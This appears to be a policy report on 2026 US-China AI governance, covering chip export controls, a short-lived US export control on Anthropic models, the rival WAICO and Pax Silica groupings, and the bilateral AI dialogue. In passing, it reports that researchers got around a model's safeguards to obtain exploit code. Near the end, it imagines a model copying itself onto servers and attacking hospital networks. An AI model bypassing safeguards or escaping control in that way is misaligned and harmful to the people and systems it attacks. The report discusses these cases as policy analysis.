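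China has also discouraged its companies from buying the chips that Washington allows. In late July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said H20 sales would resume, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip. In September the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, according to the Financial Times.

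The H200 has sold poorly too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that there had been "a paucity of orders from the Chinese", and attributed this to China's efforts to develop its own chips (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Orders may also be low because the American 25% share makes the chip less attractive, and because companies that could rent or smuggle a Blackwell had little need for an H200. If H200 orders rise once the November rule takes full effect, these reasons will look stronger than Bessent's.

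### When the United States restricted its own models

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to AI models themselves. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defence against cyberattacks.

Three days later, the company received a government order to cut off access for all foreign nationals, wherever they were. This included Anthropic's foreign employees, because American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

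The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that weaker models already on the market could find the same flaws. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, but it also trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time.

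On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited set of trusted users. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) presented this as a sign that relations between the company and the administration were improving after four months of conflict. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing, report safeguard failures faster and do more joint research.

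Accounts differ on how completely the limits ended. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, wrote in mid-July that Washington still restricted Mythos 5 to approved American users. Anthropic wrote that the government had lifted the controls, but that the company was still working with officials to arrange access for other partners, including foreign ones. Both accounts can be true, because the legal order had ended but foreign partners were still waiting for access.

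The order surprised allies more than a chip rule would have. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models* reported that the order was believed to be the first export control on specific AI models. *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quoted Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, who called the cyber risks a shared challenge and said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". The French presidential candidate Gabriel Attal compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. According to DW, more than 170 technology executives warned in an open letter that the order took strong tools away from cyber defenders.

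The G7 summit in Évian opened on 15 June, three days after the order. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". According to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*, leaders talked with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about access for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports that President Macron also looked for a solution with the companies' chief executives. Anthropic's account of how the controls ended describes new safeguards and work with American officials, and does not mention any role for other governments.

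AI Frontiers suggests that the government may have wanted to stop Fable 5 for everyone, Americans included, and used export controls because they were the tool available. No federal law gave it a general power to hold back a dangerous model. The order should not be read mainly as a measure against allies, but it affected them as if it were one, because they learned that Washington could cut off their access within hours and without explanation.

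The order did limited damage because it lasted only 18 days and comparable models stayed on sale. The German Marshall Fund, in *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, reports that leading voices called the decision an own goal, but that trust between European and American cyber specialists remained strong after years of joint work. It also reports that the order may have helped AI developers elsewhere, particularly in Asia, since Chinese models could reportedly do most of what Fable 5 did. In the longer term, the order may affect what allies build for themselves. AI Frontiers urged European governments to work with Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea so that no single government controls access. This would be a new form of cooperation, motivated by distrust of the United States.

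### Do controls hinder agreement or help it?

Critics argue that controls destroy trust and push China towards self-reliance, leaving Beijing with less reason to cooperate and Washington with less influence. The best evidence on trust is the failed Geneva meeting of 2024, where Chinese officials evidently saw AI risks and the controls as connected. China's retaliation over minerals is further evidence, since it came one day after one American rule and nine days after another.

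The evidence on self-reliance is harder to interpret. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that the controls may have helped Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers in a way that subsidies never could. This is an investment analyst's view of a market and offers little evidence about diplomacy. The weak demand for the H200 is better evidence. If the controls alone had driven China to develop its own chips, an offer of much better American ones should have slowed the effort, and apparently it didn't. Either China wanted independence anyway, or the controls convinced it that the United States could cut off supply again, even after licensing sales. The two reversals over the H20 in 2025 would have made that risk clear.

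China had also been trying to build its own chip industry long before 2022, and its government had announced a target of greater self-sufficiency in 2015. The controls may have sped up a policy that already existed.

Supporters argue that the controls make negotiation easier by preserving a lead, because a country that is well ahead can accept some shared limits without fearing that its rival will catch up. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, wants Washington to increase the controls and also seek an agreement that would place some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". He says that even escalation would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety".

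The United States has about five times China's share of the largest AI supercomputers, which is good evidence that it leads in computing power. Bessent thinks China's chips are "probably many years behind". The lead in models is much smaller, and AI Frontiers puts freely available alternatives only months behind the American frontier. The controls may explain part of the gap in computing power, but American companies would have had more money to spend than Chinese ones even without the controls.

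The second half of the argument, that the lead makes Washington willing to talk, has less support. Bessent defends the American lead as protection against "dangerous" Chinese models and also supports the talks, but that doesn't show he would refuse to talk without the lead. The United States also had a lead in 2024, when the talks made no progress. The obvious difficulty with McGuire's proposal is that China would have to accept limits on its own development from a government that was openly trying to slow it down.

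MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude chips from the AI talks altogether and reject any deal that exchanged better chips for limits on Chinese models. They also warn Washington not to use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI, since that is the purpose of export controls. Keeping the subjects separate would let technical experts compare tests without first settling the trade dispute. But both governments have to accept the separation, and in 2024 China did not. China may be more willing to now that it fears misuse of its own models, a change Singer pointed to in May.

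### What the timing can show

In 2026 talks and controls advanced together. Washington opened the way for H200 sales in January, and Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold talks on AI. The order on Anthropic's models came in June, and the Super Intelligence Dialogue was announced in September. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) noted that the bureau released the remote-access rule on 15 November, while Trump was preparing to meet Xi. The rule took effect on 19 November, the same day the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen on "minimum guardrails" for AI.

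This disproves the strongest claim against the controls, that they make agreement impossible. China knew about the new rule for several days and did not call off the meeting or refuse the guardrails. American policy was also less divided than the sequence of events might suggest. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the rule, and the Treasury secretary was one of the most prominent supporters of the talks.

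The timing does not show that the controls helped. Supporters can say that China agreed because the United States withheld its best chips. Critics can point out that the May agreement came four months after the largest easing of the controls since 2022, and that the 2024 talks failed when the limit on chip sales was stricter.

A different cause may matter more than either. MacCarthy and Schonander date the turning point to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its first Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model publicly. Anthropic excluded Chinese institutions from the group that received access, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a request from a Chinese think tank. Both governments then had a new danger to discuss, regardless of chip controls. The refusal may also have given China a further reason to want talks.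 If so, the American lead did encourage talks, but by making China more willing to hold them, not the United States.

The dates also cannot show how much more the two governments might have agreed to without the controls. The guardrails are brief political promises that require little of either side. Distrust over chips might not prevent such promises, but it could still prevent inspections or the exchange of test results that reveal what a model can do.

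A better test will come in early 2027, when the pause on the affiliates rule ends on 10 January and foreign data centres need their licences by about 17 February. If Washington lets the rule return and China responds only with measures on minerals and tariffs, the two governments will have kept AI risks separate from the trade dispute under real pressure. If China suspends the AI talks instead, that will be the clearest evidence for the critics' view since Geneva.

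## Competing organisations led by China and the United States

In 2026 China and the United States each recruited other governments into a group that does not include its rival. China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a treaty body in Shanghai that promises training and technology to developing countries. The United States expanded Pax Silica, a non-binding partnership to secure the minerals, chips and data centres that AI depends on. Some observers see the beginnings of two blocs, while others think the groups have different purposes, which would leave Washington and Beijing free to discuss dangerous models elsewhere.

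### How China came to found WAICO

President Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It was a short statement of principles, including that every country has an equal right to develop AI, that people should keep control of it, and that testing should match a system's level of risk. China also objected to exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI and supported talks within the United Nations on an institution to govern AI.

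In 2024 China focused on capacity-building, leading a General Assembly resolution in July and producing its own action plan. Premier Li Qiang then proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). Li called AI governance fragmented and asked for a framework with broad support. He warned of deepfakes, the spread of AI and false answers from chatbots, which are milder risks than those in the Bletchley Declaration.

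The conference adopted a Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. In translation, Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says AI can be "an international public good" but brings "unprecedented risk challenges". The plan supported the UN's panel and dialogue, and called on countries to test AI for risks and share information about threats.

Xi promoted the proposal again in November 2025, at a summit of Pacific economies in South Korea. President Trump skipped the leaders' sessions, which made it easier for China to present itself as the champion of cooperation. In June 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that all parties were welcome to join (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*). Twenty-nine governments signed the founding agreement on 16 July, the day before the World AI Conference opened. *WAIC 2026 seals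 major deals, deepens global ties* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026) counts the signing as an outcome of the conference, which drew officials from 102 countries and international organisations.

China's aims have changed since 2023, when it supported an institution within the UN. WAICO operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). It needed only willing signatories, whereas a UN institution would have needed the support of many governments that disagree with China. China still works through the UN as well, having voted for the scientific panel in February 2026 and taken part in the Geneva dialogue. WAICO gives it a second forum, headquartered in China.

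### What WAICO's members have agreed to

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote cooperation and governance so that AI develops in "a beneficial, safe and fair direction". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, an association of communications authorities in former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together, and supporting open-source AI.

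Three days after the signing, Xinhua listed WAICO's first priorities. The main one is capacity-building, through training, joint research and policy exchanges. WAICO will also match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and support the UN's role, including the Global Digital Compact. Safety is one of the organisation's aims but is not on the list.

Xinhua adds that membership will not affect a country's work with third parties or place "unnecessary" limits on its AI development. These terms make WAICO easy to join, but they also suggest that members will have few obligations to each other. None of the three official accounts mentions a duty to test models, report incidents or restrain companies. WAICO has a stronger legal form than any of the AI summit declarations, but it probably does not require much more of its members.

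According to Xinhua, the agreement covers WAICO's structure, decision-making and membership. The official summaries omit WAICO's organs, its funding sources and the number of ratifications the agreement needs to take effect. These details matter because an organisation with fixed dues and majority voting can act even when a few members object, while one that depends on voluntary contributions tends to do what its largest donor wants.

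Xi told the Shanghai conference that China would provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years and set up AI application centres with regional groups such as the African Union. That is 1,000 places a year, an average of seven or eight for each of the roughly 130 countries in the Group of 77. That many trained people would help a small ministry, but a country needs far more to develop its own AI.

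China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, in a decision that Xinhua published. Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China was the first country to approve it and that WAICO had 38 founding members, according to Xinhua. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to the Russian news outlet Vesti. At least two of the 38 founding members have therefore both signed the agreement and approved it domestically. WAICO was apparently not yet operating in November, since the Chinese spokesperson said its launch was still in progress.

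### Who joined and who stayed out

The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which draws on Reuters, breaks down the first signatories by region. Eight more governments signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and one more had joined by 9 November.

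| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and five others | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Cameroon, Ethiopia and eight others | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

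The United States and its main allies did not join WAICO. Ten of the original 29 signatories were African, as are at least 13 of the current 38. Participants at a Brookings Institution forum a week after the signing correctly noted that WAICO had no Western members, according to a summary by Tanner and colleagues. They also said it had few African members, which was wrong unless they meant only senior officials who signed.

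The members have different reasons to join. American sanctions or export controls cut Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Iran off from much Western technology, so Chinese AI is often their best option. Brazil, Indonesia and Vietnam can buy from both sides, so their signatures are better evidence that WAICO itself has some appeal. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China had been "making inroads" in Southeast Asia by helping countries build capacity, and that it presents itself as speaking for those left behind.

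### Pax Silica and the AI statement

The United States launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025. Seven countries signed its declaration: the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), by the Washington think tank ITIF, describes the declaration as a framework for strengthening supply chains and coordinating economic security. The partnership covers critical minerals, energy, chips, advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure. The declaration is not binding, so Pax Silica has a weaker legal form than WAICO.

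Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined the following month, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). India signed in February during its own AI summit, as Open's *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported. Ten more joined around a second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June, according to Tanner and colleagues. They were five Latin American countries (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama), Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU. With four others that had joined earlier in the year, this brought the total to 24. ITIF counted 25 by August. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

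The United States has been open about its aim of reducing global dependence on China, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Other signatories use milder language. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) refers to resilient supply chains and opportunities for European business, while Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) describes cooperation among "like-minded countries".

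Some governments may also have joined partly to protect their access to American frontier models. The summit took place while Washington was still restricting foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, and participants in the Brookings forum said that many signatories wanted reassurance that they could keep using American ones. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state in charge of Pax Silica, defended a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing advanced models, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). He saw the dangers of AI mainly as threats to infrastructure and cybersecurity.

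At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a separate Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. This statement deals with the rules for AI, while the Pax Silica declaration deals with supplies. Its signatories favour pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership* adds that the statement covers support for start-ups, research and private investment. Like the Carolina Principles that the G20 agreed in September, it is a multilateral text that the Trump administration is using to discourage regulation.

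Pax Silica's funding is modest so far. On 1 July the State Department invited applications for three agreements worth $1 million to $50 million each through its new Pax Fund. The fund reuses money from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. At most, the three agreements would total $150 million, less than 1% of the cost of an advanced chip factory, which can exceed $20 billion.

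The State Department wants to spend this money on a digital system that verifies where chips, AI equipment and minerals come from, so that approved shipments can move faster. Panama's ports and customs authorities will test it first. Participants in the Brookings forum thought the funding was too small for the ambition, though they expected Pax Silica to receive more from the CHIPS Act. They also questioned what Pax Silica could offer without a public roadmap.

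### Comparing the lists

A comparison of 24 of WAICO's 38 members with 20 of Pax Silica's 25 signatories found only Kazakhstan in both groups. A complete comparison could find others. Kazakhstan's minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, also signed the American AI statement in Washington in June, then the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. President Tokayev then offered to host WAICO's regional office for Central Asia.

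The overlap of one is weak evidence that the world is splitting, because two groups this small would be expected to share few members anyway. Nineteen of the 20 Pax Silica signatories in the comparison are states. If joining one group had no bearing on joining the other, a list of 19 and a list of 24, drawn from the UN's 193 members, would share two or three countries on average, and one or none about 28% of the time.

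America's closest allies are in Pax Silica and Russia is in WAICO, as expected. Other states divided less predictably. At least six members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia, are in WAICO, but two others, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed the Pax Silica declaration. Singapore chose Pax Silica, while its neighbours Indonesia, Brunei and Vietnam joined WAICO.

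Most countries have joined neither organisation. On the latest counts, the two groups include about 61 states between them, which leaves some 132 UN members outside both. The EU's signature arguably brings in its other member states too, but more than 100 countries would still be outside. Some of them may be waiting to see what the organisations offer, since both are new.

Kazakhstan shows that a country can belong to both organisations, at least for a while, but it may not be typical. It borders China and Russia, so it has a strong reason to stay on good terms with everyone, and its minerals make it valuable to the United States, which gives it the means to do so. A small country with no minerals or chip industry would find it harder to join Pax Silica.

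### Do rival organisations harden the division?

Several participants in the Brookings forum worried that Pax Silica and WAICO together would encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two poles. The organisations could also deepen the division in practical ways. If WAICO's members adopt common technical standards based on Chinese systems, and a member's hospitals and tax offices build their software around those standards, switching to American systems would become expensive. The Pax Silica shipping platform could have a similar effect in the other direction by making approved goods quicker to import than Chinese ones.

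Forum participants thought countries might split over standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. A split could make later agreement on frontier AI harder, because governments with different technical standards may struggle to compare safety tests. Neither organisation appears to have issued a standard yet.

The Chinese government rejects the idea that WAICO is a bloc. It says any country may join, and contrasts its approach with exclusive clubs. CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster, calls WAICO a step towards multilateralism and a response to developing countries that want to close the digital divide. Guterres's attendance at the signing gave some support to the claim that WAICO will work with the UN. In Shanghai he praised China's open-source models, but he also asked for mutually recognised governance standards on model testing and liability, which go further than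 WAICO's announced priorities.

China's account is accurate about formal membership, since Kazakhstan joined WAICO after signing the Pax Silica declaration. It is less convincing about the UN. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, already sets technical standards for AI. WAICO could strengthen that work by helping poorer members take part, or weaken it by writing competing standards. Its commitment to the UN Charter doesn't rule out either outcome.

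The two organisations arguably serve different ends. A government might need trained officials and cheap models from one and investment in its mines or ports from the other, as Kazakhstan apparently does. Neither was set up to handle AI-assisted biological weapons or loss of control, so both leave those risks to the governments best placed to deal with them. The United States and China agreed to hold their own AI talks in 2026, the same year both were recruiting members.

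That history shows that China and the United States can discuss risk while leading rival organisations. But talks between them help other countries only indirectly, and rivalry may still make wider agreement harder. A state that depends on Chinese models or American chips is less free to support a proposal its supplier dislikes.

Neither organisation includes both the United States and China, so both reduce the breadth of cooperation in that respect. This is equally consistent with the view that the window for cooperation is closing and the view that cooperation is moving into smaller groups.

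### From founding to action

Participants in the Brookings forum described WAICO as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They spoke anonymously and only a week after the signing, so this was an early impression. Nine more countries have since joined, and China and Russia have approved the agreement. This shows that governments are willing to belong to WAICO, but not that members have made clear commitments.

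Forum participants also observed that China has helped other countries build capacity more by releasing open-source models than through diplomacy. Developers can download those models whether or not their country belongs to WAICO. Some participants thought Chinese companies were beginning to become less open for commercial reasons. If that continues, WAICO membership might become more valuable because it could give members access that outsiders lack. WAICO would then look more like the exclusive clubs that China criticises.

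China has turned a founding agreement into a working institution before. Fifty countries signed the articles of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in June 2015, and the bank approved its first loans a year later. Britain, Germany and other American allies joined even though the United States opposed it. The bank had $100 billion in authorised capital, and its founding articles set out each member's share. No comparable sum has been announced for WAICO, and no major American ally has joined.

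Founding an organisation is weak evidence that it will act, and this is as true of Pax Silica as of WAICO. Membership shows which governments want to be associated with China or the United States, and what they hope to gain. Budgets, staff and finished projects would be much better evidence of cooperation. For WAICO, the first things to look for are training that would not have happened without it and a secretariat with its own money. For Pax Silica, the Panama pilot is the clearest early test, because the State Department plans to extend the system to other members only if it works there.

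## Direct talks between the United States and China

The United States and China held direct talks on AI in 2024 and again in 2026. These talks brought American and Chinese officials together, which neither WAICO nor Pax Silica does. In 2024 officials met once, in Geneva, and the two presidents later took a common position on nuclear weapons. In 2026 the presidents met three times and promised a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

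After a meeting, each government usually publishes its own account, called a readout. When both readouts use nearly the same wording, officials probably negotiated it. A claim that only one government makes may be its own interpretation, or something the other government did not want in writing.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to open government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation.

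In their readouts, both governments called the exchange constructive but also reported their complaints. The United States had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. China had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry and repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. The two governments announced no joint findings and no date for another meeting.

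Both readouts fit Singer's explanation that the Americans came to discuss extreme risks and the Chinese came to discuss export controls. Biden stayed in office for eight more months without a second round taking place, so Trump's return does not explain the failure.

Presidents Biden and Xi made more progress in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and that their countries should develop military AI prudently. Both governments included this in their readouts of the meeting. The United States had publicly made the nuclear commitment in 2022, but China's agreement to it was new.

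The statement covered the decision to launch, but not the use of AI in the early-warning systems that would inform that decision. It gave neither side a way to verify the other's compliance. It was the last official step on AI between the two governments for some time, since Biden had two months left in office.

### From a gap to a state visit

Xi raised AI with Trump during the gap, when they met in South Korea on 30 October 2025 and reached their trade truce. Fortune (2025) reported that he listed it among the areas in which the two countries could work together, which also included illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases.

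Trump then visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president since 2017. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the presidents agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that Chinese officials have used regularly since. They also agreed to hold talks on AI. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, judged that the meeting had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue", but officials took four months to give that framework any content.

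On 16 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, 2026). Four days later, he met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (eNCA, 2026) reported that officials discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI.

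China's commerce ministry called this the two governments' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The texts that followed announce a new dialogue but refer to its "next" exchange because, by the ministry's account, the first had already taken place. That first exchange came 28 months after the Geneva talks, and this time economic officials were in charge.

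### Two texts for one agreement

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published the American text on AI late that Friday night, as part of *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government published its version the next day. The table uses the wording in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*.

| | White House | Chinese government |
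|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to set up a channel for "SI incidents" | Agreement to set up a channel for "AI incidents" |

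The two versions are so similar that officials must have agreed on most of the wording, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) contains the same three points. This makes the September agreement the best documented on AI between the two governments since Lima. The texts are very short, set no aim beyond exchanging views, and name no risks.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text used "AI" throughout, as did Xinhua's report of what Xi said two months later, so the American account overstated what China had accepted, at least on this small point. The difference could cause trouble even though "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The word ordinarily means AI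 that far exceeds human ability, and a channel for incidents involving such AI might never be used.

Trump was less enthusiastic than the fact sheet suggested. During Xi's visit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report carried by ChinaTechNews.com. His position is compatible with both a warning channel and a dialogue that only exchanges views, because neither limits what American companies may build.

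China seems to have accepted the new bilateral mechanism without endorsing it as a model for other countries. On 28 September a foreign reporter suggested to Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, that the mechanism reflected the narrower American approach of safety warnings between particular parties, and asked whether China was changing its position. Guo did not answer directly, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. He repeated that the UN should be the main channel, and added that China was willing to keep in touch with the United States through government talks on AI.

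*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, found no major breakthroughs at the summit and described the one-page Chinese statement as light on details. The two governments agreed to extend their trade truce by two months and, according to China's foreign ministry, to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

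### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

The third meeting took place on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. It is harder to establish what the presidents agreed there, because the two governments did not publish matching texts. The White House appears not to have published a fact sheet on the meeting.

*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) gives the Chinese side's account, published by Xinhua. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the security risks of AI, and should ensure that it "always remains under human control". Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, but Xinhua does not say whether it will cover AI.

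Bessent gave the main American account in a television interview the next day. He said it was very important that the two presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, and called this one of the chief results of Trump's trip, according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026).

Xinhua's account does not mention military decisions, and China does not appear to have confirmed Bessent's version elsewhere. Xi's remark about human control is consistent with that version, but he was talking about AI as a whole. Most likely, the presidents discussed human control in general terms, and Bessent reported the part that mattered most to Washington. Given what happened over "super intelligence", there is reason to wait for a Chinese text before relying on Bessent's version.

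If Bessent is right, the Shenzhen commitment is much broader than the Lima one, covering every military decision that involves AI rather than one decision about nuclear weapons. But its wording is weaker, because a person could be "involved" in a decision merely by switching on the system that makes it, whereas the Lima statement called for human control. Diplomats at the Geneva conference on autonomous weapons were arguing about this issue in the same week. The Lima commitment is still firmer, because both governments wrote it down.

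The phrase "minimum guardrails" needs similar caution. It comes from BigGo Finance, a site that summarises market news, and nothing like it appears in Xinhua's account. BigGo Finance also reports that Trump said the two leaders shared a strong interest in superintelligence but did not define it. If the phrase is accurate, it may reflect a modest change from September, when Trump was reluctant to add guardrails, or it may only describe the general remarks about human control.

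### Whether the dialogue met in November

Both September texts included a promise of another exchange by the end of November. On 8 October a reporter asked Mao Ning, another Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao told the reporter to ask the responsible Chinese department but did not name it, according to Wallstreetcn, a financial news site.

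Bessent gave more detail on 10 November in remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) called the plan a "Shenzhen dialogue". Two weeks later, after the leaders had met, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the next exchange as due in November, in an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin.

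As of 5 December, there appears to be no public report, in English or Chinese, of a separate meeting of the dialogue. Officials may have met privately, or the meeting may have been delayed. The governments could also count the presidents' own conversation as the promised exchange, which would formally satisfy the deadline but give technical experts no time together. A short delay would matter little, but silence is a worse sign, because governments that wanted credit for the dialogue would normally announce a meeting.

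### What an alert would involve

Berlin or Brasília could reasonably want to know how the incident channel works, because an AI incident that alarms Washington and Beijing could easily affect other countries too. So far neither government has explained it. They have left at least six matters open:

- Which incidents call for an alert. Berkowitz noted in September that this was unclear, and it still is.
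- How soon a government must send one, and how much it must reveal.
- Who staffs the channel on each side.
- What the government that receives an alert is expected to do. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no answer to this or to the question of staff, two days before the Shenzhen meeting.
- What happens if a government fails to report an incident.
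- Which ministries lead the wider dialogue, and at what level.

Negotiators know about these gaps. In early October, a person involved on the Chinese side told 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short in September and that the two governments planned to take up specific problems in November. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the article that reported these remarks, proposes an agenda that probably reflects official thinking, given the account's state link. The two sides would first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then set rules on which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and with what consequences for a government that stays silent.

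Suppose an American company discovers that a model it was testing has copied itself onto rented servers in several countries and is breaking into hospital networks in China. The company first has to tell its own government. Officials in Washington then have to decide whether to warn Beijing at once or wait until they are sure. If they warn Beijing at once, they will know little and will reveal a weakness in an American model, but if they wait, the warning may come too late to help.

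Meanwhile, Beijing would see an attack by American software. One of Bessent's stated aims for the dialogue is to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack is the misunderstanding to worry about most. A quick message that the attack was an accident could prevent retaliation, but a government that had attacked on purpose would send the same message. The message would be believable only if it included technical information that Chinese experts could check, and the two governments would need to have agreed beforehand what that information would be.

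As Abiri points out, even a well-designed channel for incident reports would help only after something has gone wrong. Abiri argues that the talks should next address what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices is a step in that direction, but it would not oblige any company to follow them. Abiri thinks an idea that has become official US policy stands in the way, and Trump's remark about guardrails suggests that policy would be hard to change.

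### Why the talks resumed

Xi had named AI as a subject for cooperation in October 2025, so China showed some willingness to cooperate before the events that observers usually credit. But leaders routinely list shared interests as a courtesy, and China may have wanted to talk mainly about chips, as it did in Geneva. The change was clearer in Washington. According to Berkowitz, Trump had said that the main thing in AI was to beat China. By September, his Treasury secretary was proposing to discuss AI risks with China.

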